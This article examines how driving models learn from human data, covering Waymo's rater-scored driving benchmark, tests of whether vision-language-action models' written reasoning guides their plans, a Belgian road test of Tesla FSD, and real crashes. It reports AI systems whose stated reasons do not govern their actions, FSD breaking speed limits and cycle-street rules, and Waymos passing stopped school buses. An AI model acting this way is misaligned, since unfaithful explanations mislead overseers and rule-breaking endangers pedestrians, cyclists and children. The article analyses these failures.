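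Software searched Waymo's driving logs for these scenes using written rules and existing labels for road users and maps, and Google's Gemini model searched for unusual objects. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the automated search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of that selection, or about 0.03% of all the miles. (Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for the related competition, gives 0.003%, but the mileage supports the higher figure.) Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles. These scenes are unusual, but far more common than the once-in-a-million-hours events that only a large fleet is likely to record.

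Waymo sorts the scenes into 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, manoeuvres on multi-lane roads, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, vehicles cutting in, debris, special vehicles such as ambulances, a hand-picked "spotlight" group, and others. The largest are intersections, debris and pedestrians. Animals count as debris, so the birds share a category with boxes and broken glass. A model's average score for that category is therefore a poor measure of how the model responds to animals. The dataset's web page, *End-to-End Driving*, also shows a deer at night and a car driving against the traffic at 70 mph.

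The rules for pedestrians select scenes in which someone is hard to see, behaves unexpectedly or does something unsafe. A person who hesitates at the kerb and then stays there may meet none of these criteria, so the dataset may contain few such scenes.

### Why distance from the recording misleads

The usual open-loop measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions. Suppose an obstacle blocks the middle of the road and the recorded driver passed two metres to the left of it. A plan to pass two metres to the right is four metres from the recording at the obstacle. A plan to drive straight into the obstacle is only two metres from the recording, so it gets the better score.

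Some newer measures check for collisions instead, but they require the position of every road user, and labelling each bird in a flock is hard. They also penalise leaving the road, even when that is safest.

### How the ratings become a score

Waymo's raters first watched each segment and picked its critical moment. They were told to choose a frame in which the car had already begun to respond, for example by braking. This is an odd choice for a test of anticipation, because a model could just continue the car's recent motion, as Ego-MLP did on nuScenes.

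An existing prediction model then generated up to 64 paths from that moment, and software narrowed them to a varied group, usually fewer than 12. The raters chose three, including at least one they considered appropriate. Each path started with 10 points. Raters deducted two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They could deduct more when several faults occurred together. The best path in each scene had to score at least 6.

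The raters could also see what other road users did next, so if a pedestrian looked about to step out but stayed on the kerb, a rater could easily call a stop unnecessary even though a good driver would have stopped. Courtesy is not one of the criteria, so stopping for somebody who has no right of way can lose points for efficiency but can't gain any.

The rater feedback score compares a model's path with the three rated paths at two moments, three and five seconds ahead. Each rated path has a tolerance around it. At three seconds this is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road, and at five seconds it is 1.8 and 7.2 metres. These values apply when the rated path starts at about 40 km/h or more, and they shrink to half for very slow starts. For a path with rating s, the model gets

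s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

where m is the model's distance from that path divided by the tolerance, using whichever direction gives the larger result. Inside the tolerance, m is at most 1 and the model gets the full rating. At twice the tolerance it gets a tenth of the rating. The model keeps its best result from the three paths at each moment, and its score for the scene is the average of the two moments, with a minimum of 4. Waymo's competition rules match the model to the closest rated path instead of the best-scoring one, which should usually give the same result.

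In an invented scene, a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian at the kerb. The recorded driver carried on, and the raters gave that path 7. They gave 9 to a path that brakes immediately at 4 m/s² and stops after 24 metres, and 4 to one that swerves into the next lane. Four models would score as follows:

| Model's plan | Average distance from the recording | Rater feedback score |
|---|---|---|
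| Carries on, as the driver did | 0 m | 7.0 |
| Brakes gently at 0.8 m/s² | 3.6 m | 4.9 |
| Stops, braking 0.3 seconds later than the rated stop | 14.6 m | 9.0 |
| Stops, braking 0.6 seconds later than the rated stop | 12.2 m | 4.2 |

After five seconds, the car in the third row is 41 metres behind where the recorded driver was. But it is within 3.4 metres of the rated stop at the first moment and 4.2 metres at the second, so it gets the full 9 points.

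The gently braking car follows the policy from the original kerb example that couldn't detect the cue. At three seconds it is close enough to the recorded path to score 7. At five seconds it is 10 metres behind, so it scores 7 × 0.1^(10/7.2 − 1), or about 2.9, and the average is 4.9. Ranking by average distance would put this plan far above either stop.

The tolerances can also hide serious mistakes. The car that scores 9 stops about four metres beyond the rated stop, which could put it on a crossing. Waymo made the tolerance four times as long as it is wide because cameras are poor at judging depth. Because the minimum score is 4, a plan that hits the pedestrian can't score less than a harmless wrong turn. A model that scored 4 in 18% of scenes and 9 in the rest would average 8.1.

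The ratings agree fairly well with results from simulated driving. In its supplement, the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), reports simulations in which a car followed the rated paths while other road users reacted to it. The ratings agreed with simulator measures such as collisions and progress on which path was best 82% of the time, while average distance agreed with them 51% of the time. The simulator's measures also leave out courtesy, so this agreement can't show whether the ratings reward it.

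### Scores since 2025

Waymo's baseline is a simplified driving model built on Gemini. It receives no earlier images, so it cannot detect a slowing gait. All eight camera views are combined into one picture of 768 by 768 pixels, so a turned head appears in little detail. On an internal test, the starting version scored 7.14. The score rose to 7.22 after training on the new dataset, then to 7.30 with more cameras and 7.39 with several sampled plans.

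On the public test, a lightweight model called Swin-Trajectory scored 7.543, slightly more than the baseline. Poutine, which won the 2025 competition, scored 7.986. It generates text reasoning before planning, and its training included reinforcement learning with the rater feedback score as the reward. Another entrant, AutoVLA, used average distance as its reward and scored 7.556, though the two models differed in other ways.

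According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not running a formal competition in 2026, but researchers can still submit models. *DriveMA* (2026) reports a score of 8.079 for a model that names its manoeuvre before planning a path. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.110, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports 8.135 with an adapted NVIDIA model. Scores have risen by about 0.6 points since Swin-Trajectory, on a scale from 4 to 10.

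GGDriver uses no written reasoning. It proposes 64 paths, examines in detail the parts of the camera images that each path would pass through, and then ranks the paths. In scenes with pedestrians it scored 8.10, the highest of the ten methods that Sun and colleagues compare. They call it a pure imitation-learning planner, but it learned how to rank the paths from human ratings, so it did not learn only by copying drivers.

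Xu and colleagues compared 19 submissions and found only a mild relationship between average distance from the reference path and the rater feedback score. In the *DriveMA* results, for example, the FROST-Drive model was further from the path than Swin-Trajectory (3.57 metres against 2.81) but had a higher rater score (7.856 against 7.543).

Newer results suggest a closer relationship. Across the ten methods that Sun and colleagues compare, the correlation between distance and rater score is −0.42, where −1 would mean that shorter distances always went with higher scores. Without FROST-Drive, it is −0.89. However, the competition measures distance from the path that raters scored highest, not from the recording, so we would expect shorter distances to go with higher scores.

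### Writing down a reason before acting

Some developers hope that a model will handle rare scenes better if it reasons about them in words. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces words and driving actions. The model writes a short explanation, for example that it will stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, and then plans the next six seconds of driving. If the explanation guides the plan, it would be useful evidence that the model represents what the pedestrian is doing.

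NVIDIA trained the model in three stages, starting from a vision-language model. In the first stage, the model learned to drive from recordings by predicting acceleration and curvature at 64 points along the path. A separate decoder also learned to turn the model's internal state into a smooth path, and it runs fast enough for a real car.

In the second stage, the model learned to imitate written explanations. NVIDIA labelled 700,000 video segments with a driving decision from a fixed list and the causes of that decision. Large models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the labels, and humans checked about 10%, which NVIDIA considers essential. The causes had to be visible in the two seconds before the decision. For sudden events, NVIDIA usually marked the decision half a second before the driver reacted. This is a better design for learning cues than Waymo's critical moments because the car's motion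 doesn't yet reveal the driver's response.

The labelling scheme includes a type of scene NVIDIA calls "no yield", in which people intend to cross but wait, either because the car has priority or because they are letting it pass. Labellers therefore judged intent directly, and Alpamayo-R1 isn't evidence that a model can learn intent from driving alone. In their explanations, the labellers also guessed the drivers' reasons from video and data about the car's motion.

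The third stage was reinforcement learning with three rewards. A large reasoning model graded each explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference. A simple program gave 1 if the stated decision matched the planned movement and 0 otherwise. The last reward favoured smooth paths that avoided collisions and stayed close to the human driver's.

To find out what the explanations add, the researchers compared three versions with 0.5 billion parameters. Each produced six plans, and the error was the average distance between the recording and the closest of the six:

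| What the model produces | Error in ordinary scenes | Error in hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Names of manoeuvres, then path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Explanation, then path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

Explanations reduced the error by about 13% in hard scenes and 5% in ordinary ones. About half of the improvement in hard scenes came from naming manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate", without giving reasons. The error measure also doesn't require a model to choose between waiting and proceeding. If its six plans include both, it gets credit whichever the driver did.

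NVIDIA also reports that in closed-loop testing, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users than it did with a path-only model. The test had only 75 scenarios, and the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

NVIDIA has since produced Alpamayo 1.5. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested it and Alpamayo-R1 in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They say that the two models share a design, but that the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had only supervised training, while version 1.5 also had reinforcement learning.

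### Does the stated reason govern the action?

Rewarding consistency doesn't guarantee that the explanation guides the plan. The model could plan a stop from the images alone and then write an explanation to match. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns about this kind of after-the-fact rationalisation.

Manalu and colleagues tested for it by editing the explanations of four models while leaving the images unchanged. Some edits reversed the decision, so that "stop to yield to the pedestrian" became a statement that the path was clear. They also reworded each explanation without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the rewording. Reversing or replacing the meaning moved the planned path much less than blanking out the cameras did. That is a very demanding comparison, though, because a model with no view of the road should plan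 quite differently.

They also used an image editor to remove the object named in the explanation, such as a pedestrian, and ran the model again. If the pedestrian was the reason for stopping, both the explanation and the path should change. Overall, they concluded that the models' reasoning and driving were only weakly connected.

Chembu and colleagues hid different inputs from Alpamayo 1.5 and found that its explanation had no measurable influence on its path. The images and the car's past motion determined the path, and the researchers call the model's reasoning "ornamental".

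Seo and Joa did find an influence in the same model. Its decoder starts from random noise and turns it into a path in a series of steps. At each step, they calculated the next adjustment once with the explanation (v_with) and once without it (v_without), then combined the two:

v_without + w × (v_with − v_without)

When w is 0, the decoder ignores the explanation. When w is 1, the model behaves as NVIDIA designed it, and higher values exaggerate the explanation's effect. Seo and Joa also trained small networks to choose w at each step, and let every version drive in 300 simulated scenes:

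| Weight given to the explanation | Scenes passed | Collisions where the car was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 254 | 10 |
| 1 | 252 | 13 |
| Chosen at each step | 262 | 7 |

If the explanation had no effect, v_with and v_without would be the same and changing w would do nothing. But each version drove each scene only once, so the gap between 243 and 252 could be due to chance. Removing the explanation may also degrade the output of a decoder trained to use one.

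The two findings may be compatible. An effect that is tiny on average can still decide whether the car brakes in a few difficult scenes. The explanation could also influence the plan through its presence or wording rather than the reason it gives. Manalu and colleagues tested this most directly by editing the explanations, and they found that meaning had little effect.

A strong connection between a model's explanations and its driving would not always be desirable, because the explanations can be wrong. Seo and Joa cite earlier work in which fewer than half of a driving model's explanations matched the scene. In one of their own examples, the explanation called for a lane change that the road didn't allow, and the unmodified model followed it. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make explanations more accurate. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examined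 this kind of training in a leading driving model and found a tension between better driving and better reasoning.

### When people disagree about what to do

Written reasoning can't settle which response is right in a scene where sensible people prefer different ones. *Language2Drive* (2026) examined 203 of Waymo's rated scenes and found that in 126 of them the candidate paths included opposing choices, such as stopping or going, or different speeds. The raters may still have agreed about which option was better in those scenes, but Xu and colleagues don't report how often they did.

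Suppose 60 of 100 recorded drivers wait for a pedestrian at the kerb and the other 40 proceed. The standard error of the 60% estimate is about five percentage points. With 10,000 drivers it falls to half a point, so a model can learn the split accurately. A car that takes the most common action will always wait, while one that chooses at random in proportion to the drivers will proceed 40% of the time. The recordings don't show which policy is better, so a developer still has to decide what the car should do.

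Better cameras would help if the drivers who waited noticed a glance that the recordings missed. But if all 100 drivers saw the same thing and weighed a short delay against courtesy differently, recording more driving won't remove the split.

Average ratings can hide this kind of disagreement. If half the raters give waiting 10 and proceeding 6, and the other half do the reverse, both options average 8. They would also average 8 if every rater thought both were slightly flawed and gave each an 8. Publishing each rater's scores separately, as the PSI dataset does with its annotators' judgements of intent, would let readers distinguish the two cases.

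Guan and colleagues note that preference labels also depend on what developers tell the raters and how they present the scene. Under Waymo's rules, stopping for a pedestrian who then stays on the kerb could lose a point for unnecessary braking and score 9, while driving past scores 10. If Waymo also deducted two points for making a pedestrian wait, driving past would score 8, and the same raters would prefer the stop.

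## Courtesy and speeding: a Belgian road test of Tesla's system

Waymo's raters judged paths on a screen, but in July 2026 the Belgian group Johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested a Tesla on public streets. The car used Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives while a human watches and remains responsible. The group's summary, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), published on 24 September, reports that the car was considerate to people on foot but often broke the speed limit. This raises the question of whether a model that learns courtesy from human drivers also learns their bad habits.

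### Three days in Brussels

The testers drove one new Model 3 for about 400 km between 17:00 on 20 July and 10:00 on 22 July, according to Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* and The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*. The car ran software 2026.21.100 with FSD v14.2.2.6, and the roads were dry.

The main test covered 29 stretches of 30 km/h road in the Brussels region. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of them (55%). It also broke the 20 km/h limit in 5 of 12 residential zones (42%). On six cycle streets, where cars may not overtake cyclists, it repeatedly tried to overtake them, and the supervising driver had to stop some of the attempts.

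Press reports give 44 km/h as the car's average speed where it broke the 30 km/h limit. Auto.cz explains that this is the average of the highest speeds the car reached on those stretches, so its actual average speed there was lower. In residential zones, the average of its highest speeds was about 26 km/h.

The 55% may also overstate how often the car sped. The testers made 59 passes over the 29 stretches but reported results by stretch. If one fast pass was enough to fail a stretch, a car that sped on a third of its passes would fail about 55% of stretches after driving each one twice. The sample is also small. Even if the testers had picked the 29 stretches at random, 16 failures would be compatible with a true failure rate between about 36% and 74%.

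Still, a peak of 44 km/h is dangerous on a street designed for 30. A car braking at 4 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 19 metres from 44 km/h. At the point where the slower car has stopped, the faster one is still travelling at about 32 km/h. Schmidt and Färber found that pedestrians judge a gap by the car's distance, so a faster car would also make them more likely to step out too late.

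### How much the yielding proves

According to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), the group reported that FSD "behaved cautiously and courteously around pedestrians and cyclists, often yielding proactively". This is better evidence than Tesla's videos of birds because the group chose the routes and Tesla didn't select which clips to show. The group also wants regulators to reconsider FSD's approval, so it has no obvious reason to overstate how well FSD drives.

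The testers said the car "often" yielded but gave no count. If they had recorded 50 pedestrians who wanted to cross and the car had yielded to 45, readers could have put its yielding rate between about 78% and 97%. Readers would also need to know how often Brussels drivers yield at the same places, because a car that yields no more often than they do isn't especially courteous.

Some of the yielding may also have been required by law. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* mentions the car's caution towards pedestrians at zebra crossings, where drivers in Belgium must give way to anyone on the crossing or about to step onto it. The car still has to judge who is about to step out, so stopping there is relevant to reading intent, but it is weaker evidence of courtesy than yielding to a pedestrian who has no right of way.

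The testers would also have had to record how often the car drove on past people who weren't going to cross, to rule out that it stops for everyone near a kerb. The speeding makes it less likely that the car was just cautious in general, because a cautious car would have kept to 30 km/h. But a car could produce both results without inferring what anyone intended, if it drove at whatever speed limit its software identified, right or wrong, and braked whenever a person came near its path.

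The test also doesn't show why the car yields to pedestrians. As with the birds, the cause could be imitation or reinforcement learning, and Tesla may also have made the European version more cautious to get it approved. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says it examined the system for more than a year and a half on its test track and on public roads. The yielding is therefore modest evidence that the car reacts well to pedestrians, but weak evidence that it learned to do so by copying people.

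Tesla has far more data than a three-day test can provide, but its published comparisons cover collisions, which a car can avoid without yielding to anybody who is waiting. Auto.cz reports Tesla's claim that cars using FSD had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas, based on more than 100 million kilometres in five European countries. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online collection of its safety studies, acknowledges that the fleet-wide comparisons don't control for traffic density, weather or time of day.

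### Was the speeding copied from drivers?

Woodard (2026) jokes about the system's similarity to human drivers in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, but imitation could be the cause of the speeding, since plenty of people drive at 40 km/h or more in a 30 km/h zone.

The speeding may have another cause, since the car's screen showed the wrong limit on about 90% of the stretches. It often showed 30 km/h when the car passed the sign, then changed to 50 a few seconds later without a new sign, and the car adjusted its speed to match. Autoblog.nl reports that a Citroën C3 with ordinary sign recognition showed the right limit throughout on the same routes, so the signs were not the problem.

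An out-of-date map or a missing local rule could cause this error. The usual limit in Belgian towns is 50 km/h, but the Brussels region lowered its default to 30 in 2021. Software that fell back on the national default would show 50, the wrong limit the testers saw.

A wrong limit on the screen doesn't explain everything, though. If the screen showed the wrong limit on about 26 of the 29 stretches and the car sped on 16, then on at least 10 stretches it showed the wrong limit but the car stayed within the actual one. Traffic, speed bumps or narrow streets could have slowed the car, or it could have learned from drivers who go slowly on such streets. Knowing how often the car sped when the screen was right would be more useful, but there were only about three such stretches, far too few to draw a conclusion.

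The test does help assess two other explanations. The Speed Offset setting lets the driver allow FSD to exceed the limit. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* reports Tesla's position that the human remains in control when using it. The testers set the offset to zero, chose the Standard driving mode and switched off another setting, Contextual Max Speed. If those settings work as described, the driver hadn't asked for the extra speed.

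Tesla has also said that FSD matches the speed of surrounding traffic, according to The Straits Times. That would be a kind of imitation on the road, separate from anything learned in training. But following a fast car can't explain the speeding on stretches where the car had no vehicle or red light in front of it. It sped slightly more often there, on 59% of the clearly marked stretches, and its average top speed was about 46 km/h.

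A longer trial in Australia provides better evidence that FSD misinterprets limits. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that over 100 days, researchers had to intervene more than 90% of the time at time-restricted limits such as school zones. In one case, the car slowed down for a school zone in the evening. Few human drivers would have demonstrated that behavior, and it looks like a failure to read the times on the sign. A car that makes this error can also speed past a school in the morning.

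A driving model could make the same mistake on cycle streets because it has seen too few of them to learn the local rules, or because it has seen enough to imitate drivers who break those rules. FSD didn't show the right speed limit on any of the six streets, and in one of the group's videos it tries several times to overtake a cyclist. Overtaking a cyclist with enough room is normal and legal in most of the world, so a model trained mainly elsewhere would have learned to do it. Belga News Agency's *Two out of three of Flemish municipalities have at least one cycle-friendly* puts the total length of cycle streets at 619 km in Flanders and only 27 km in Brussels. Recordings from those streets might not help much, since the rules there are "frequently disregarded", according to Travel Tomorrow.

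Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring how fast local people drive on each stretch. If FSD copied them, its speed should rise and fall with theirs from street to street, even where the displayed limit was the same. If it was following the wrong limit, correcting the limit in the software should stop the speeding. Both explanations could be true, in which case the correction would remove only part of the speeding.

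### Rolling stops, programmed and learned

Tesla has had a similar problem with stop signs, whose cause is known. In early 2022 it recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because FSD could roll through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 mph. The car did this only if the driver had enabled the feature, the roads had limits of 30 mph or less, and the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla's engineers had programmed this human-looking behaviour with explicit conditions, and they removed it with a software update.

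Tesla later replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a network trained on human driving, and rolling stops became a problem with the training data. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that very few drivers stop completely at stop signs and that Tesla had to look for recordings of those who do. An observer on the street could not have told a programmed rolling stop from a learned one, and it is just as hard to tell from outside whether the speeding in Brussels was programmed or learned.

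Mobileye's co-founder Amnon Shashua and chief technology officer Shai Shalev-Shwartz use such cases to criticise end-to-end imitation. They argue that training favours common behaviour, even when it is wrong and the correct behaviour is rare. Mobileye sells carmakers driver-assistance systems that combine learned parts with explicit rules, so it benefits if carmakers distrust Tesla's method. The argument is still sound, because the imitation loss doesn't depend on whether the driver was right. It also complicates Elluswamy's claim that models trained on human data learn human values, since most people who roll through stop signs would probably agree that drivers should stop.

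The usual reply is that developers can remove bad driving from the recordings, give good driving more weight in training, or correct the model afterwards with reinforcement learning.

### When 5% of drivers do the right thing

Suppose a developer has 10,000 recordings of drivers at stop signs. The driver stops fully in 500 of them and rolls through at 8 km/h in the other 9,500. A model that outputs probabilities will learn to give stopping a 5% probability, and if it always takes the most likely action, it will never stop.

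If each full stop counts w times in training, full stops make up this share of the total weight:

0.05w / (0.05w + 0.95)

A weight of 19 raises the share to 50%, and 171 raises it to 90%. That would be enough if drivers chose at random whether to stop, but they are more likely to stop when somebody is coming. Suppose another road user is near the junction in 1,000 of the recordings, and drivers stop in 400 of those. The junction is empty in the other 9,000, and drivers stop in only 100. A model that can tell the two situations apart would learn these rates:

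| Weight on each full stop | Full stops overall | With another road user near | At an empty junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| 19 | 50% | 93% | 18% |
| 171 | 90% | 99% | 66% |

With a weight of 19 on full stops, the training set looks balanced, but the model still rolls through 82% of empty junctions. To bring the share of full stops to 50% in both situations, the developer would need a weight of 89 for full stops at empty junctions and only 1.5 for those at other junctions. The developer would therefore have to know in advance that the presence of other people matters.

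Heavy weights also make the model depend on a few drivers. With a weight of 171, the 500 full stops supply nine tenths of the training signal at stop signs, so the model may also learn any odd habits those drivers have. With a weight of 19, a model that predicts a single speed by squared error would average the two behaviours, as in the kerb example, and cross the line at 4 km/h, which is still a rolling stop. The developer of such a model would do better to leave out the rolling stops, but could keep the earlier part of those recordings, in which the drivers approach the junction properly.

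Reinforcement learning can get the same result with a penalty k for rolling through. With p as the probability of stopping and λ as the weight of the imitation term, as in the example of the waiting pedestrian, training maximises

−k(1 − p) + λ(0.05 ln p + 0.95 ln(1 − p))

The best p is 50% when k is 1.8 times λ, and 90% when k is about 9.4 times λ. The same penalty applies at empty junctions, and the developer needs no extra recordings of drivers who stopped. So the rarity of correct behaviour is an obstacle for plain imitation, but developers can overcome it if they can specify what is correct.

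Violations are easy to detect at a stop sign, because software can check whether the car's speed reached zero. Speeding is harder to detect, because the filter or the penalty needs the right limit for every street. If Tesla's training data contained the same error as the screen in Brussels, a driver doing 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone would count as obeying a limit of 50. The filter would keep the recording as an example of good driving, and the penalty would not apply. A wrong limit could directly cause speeding on the road and also let bad demonstrations into training.

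For the same reason, more local driving won't necessarily solve the problem. The Straits Times reports that a spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry told Reuters FSD is "a learning system that continuously processes new and additional information". If that information includes Belgian drivers overtaking on cycle streets and nobody filters out those examples, the system will become more likely to break the rule.

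Courtesy is the hardest trait to select for in driving data, because a driver's speed and steering may not show whether anyone wanted to cross. To give more weight to considerate drivers, a developer would first have to identify the pedestrians who did. PIE's researchers needed up to 15 human ratings per pedestrian for this, and a developer who wanted to train a network to replace those ratings would already need a model that reads intent.

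## Animals, children and school buses: what happened on real roads

A three-day test like the one in Brussels is too short to catch rare failures. Most evidence of such failures comes from crashes, near misses and the investigations that follow them.

A self-driving car can hit somebody because its software didn't detect them or wrongly predicted what they would do. It can also predict correctly but respond badly, or break a traffic rule without misjudging anyone. Only a wrong prediction is a failure to read intent. The incidents in this section also don't test imitation alone, especially those involving Waymo, which trains its software in other ways too.

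### Clips from inside Tesla

For a May 2026 investigation of Tesla's FSD, Reuters interviewed nine former data labellers and a former self-driving engineer. Labellers watch video from customers' cars, mark good and bad driving, and report problems to engineers. They described clips of cars hitting cats, dogs and deer, sometimes without braking first. Two former employees recalled videos from 2025 in which cars nearly hit children. Two others said they had seen drivers take over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise someone in a crosswalk.

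Reuters did not see the clips, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. Labellers see only the clips that Tesla assigns to them, and one team worked specifically on near misses with pedestrians. So the clips are as selective as Elluswamy's videos of birds, but lean towards failures. Elluswamy says people have driven over 10 billion miles with FSD. If it hit an animal once every million miles, there would be 10,000 collisions to film, and a labeller could easily see one every week. The interviews are therefore good evidence that these failures happen, but not that they are common.

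These incidents also don't show which step failed. A car that hits a deer without braking may have failed to detect it, or detected it and predicted that it would stay on the verge. A car that hits a cat could even have copied human drivers, some of whom won't brake hard for a small animal when a lorry is close behind. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian in a crosswalk looks the same on video as one that recognises the pedestrian and expects them to wait. To distinguish these explanations, an investigator would need the software's record of what it detected and predicted before each impact.

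On 3 October 2026, Elon Musk announced that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10, according to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. He said the main remaining problem was to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". A network has to detect an animal before it can read the movement of the animal's legs.

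### A death on a California freeway

Difficulty seeing the pedestrian may also explain a fatal crash on 22 October 2026. At about 2:35 a.m., a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old man walking across Interstate 80 in Vallejo. The driver told the California Highway Patrol (CHP) that FSD was on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026). The CHP's preliminary review of the dashcam video found the car was travelling at about 70 mph (113 km/h) when the man walked onto the freeway from the right shoulder. The car braked and veered left, but its right front hit him. At least one other vehicle appears to have hit him afterwards.

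These findings date from the day of the crash, when the CHP was still investigating. The only evidence that FSD was on is the driver's word. The CHP's statement, quoted in NDTV's *Tesla In Full Self-Driving Mode Hits And Kills Elderly Man*, describes "the Tesla's brakes being applied as the vehicle steered to the left", but it is unclear whether the software or the driver braked and steered.

CBS News' *Pedestrian killed in overnight crash on I-80 in Vallejo* puts the Tesla in the second lane from the left. If the man had to cross two other lanes first, each 3.7 metres wide, a rough estimate is that he would have needed a little over five seconds at a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s. The Tesla would have covered about 165 metres in that time, and it could have stopped within 122 metres by braking at 4 m/s². So a car that detected him when he left the shoulder could have stopped without braking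 hard, but only if its cameras could see someone that far away in the dark.

He was walking towards the Tesla's lane, so once the car detected him, even a program that only extended his current motion would have predicted that he would enter it. If FSD was driving, late detection is therefore the most likely failure. But the failure could also have been a late prediction, which would look the same on the video. In the policies that Jeon and colleagues probed, the danger signal became concentrated only in the last second before a collision.

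### A cat under a Waymo

In October 2025, a Waymo taxi in San Francisco crushed Kit Kat, a well-known neighbourhood cat, according to the Associated Press' *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026). Waymo said the cat ran under the car as it started to move, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes' *האתגר המפתיע של המונית האוטונומית של מאסק*. But the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) describes video evidence that the cat had been under the car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car, trying to lure the cat out. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong.

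A human driver couldn't have seen a cat under the car either, but would probably have wondered why a woman was crouching beside the car. Waymo's software could have correctly predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, and the car would still have killed the cat. To avoid this, a system would have to treat her behaviour as evidence of something it couldn't see. A network could in principle learn this from recordings of human drivers who waited in such situations, but there would be very few of them. A rule against moving off while someone crouches beside the car would be simpler. The published accounts don't establish whether the car detected the woman.

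Weeks later, another Waymo hit an unleashed dog in San Francisco. The dog badly injured its hip, and its owners had it put down because they couldn't afford the treatment, according to *Koppla husdjuren* on the Swedish site Dagens PS. Waymo says both animals appeared suddenly and from difficult angles.

### A child outside a school

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. She had minor injuries. The most detailed account is the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five cars were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth car on the side away from the Waymo, then ran between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h).

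In a statement included in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), Waymo says its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before it hit her. It adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If these figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have had at 14 mph, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed.

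But the comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph, so it measures only how quickly each one reacts. If both brake at 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, the difference between 14 and 6 mph comes from the human braking about a quarter of a second later. A human driver who noticed children, a crossing guard and a queue of cars dropping pupils off might already have been driving more slowly.

A slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over every metre. By Waymo's figures, it fell from 289 (17²) to 36 (6²), a drop of 253. A car travelling at 15 mph starts at only 225 (15²), so it would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had braked equally hard from the same distance. The speeds are approximate, and a slower car would have been somewhere else when she ran out. But she was coming from the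 car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had almost got past it.

The limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, from the local site Santa Monica Next, infers that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. That is possible, but the Waymo had just turned left after dropping off a passenger and may still have been accelerating. If it was accelerating at more than about 0.7 m/s², a gentle rate, it would have left the school zone at less than 15 mph.

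The car in front of the girl hid her movements, so the software probably had no chance to read her intent from them. The better question is whether it should have expected a hidden child and driven more slowly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, opened an investigation on 28 January. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), it will examine whether the self-driving car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time. Neither agency's published documents give a cause.

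### How predicting intent made Waymos pass school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. NHTSA opened its first investigation of Waymo and school buses on 17 October 2025, after media reports of a Waymo driving around a stopped bus, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025). By then Austin's school district was also recording violations.

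Waymo explained one cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025. Its software is supposed to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

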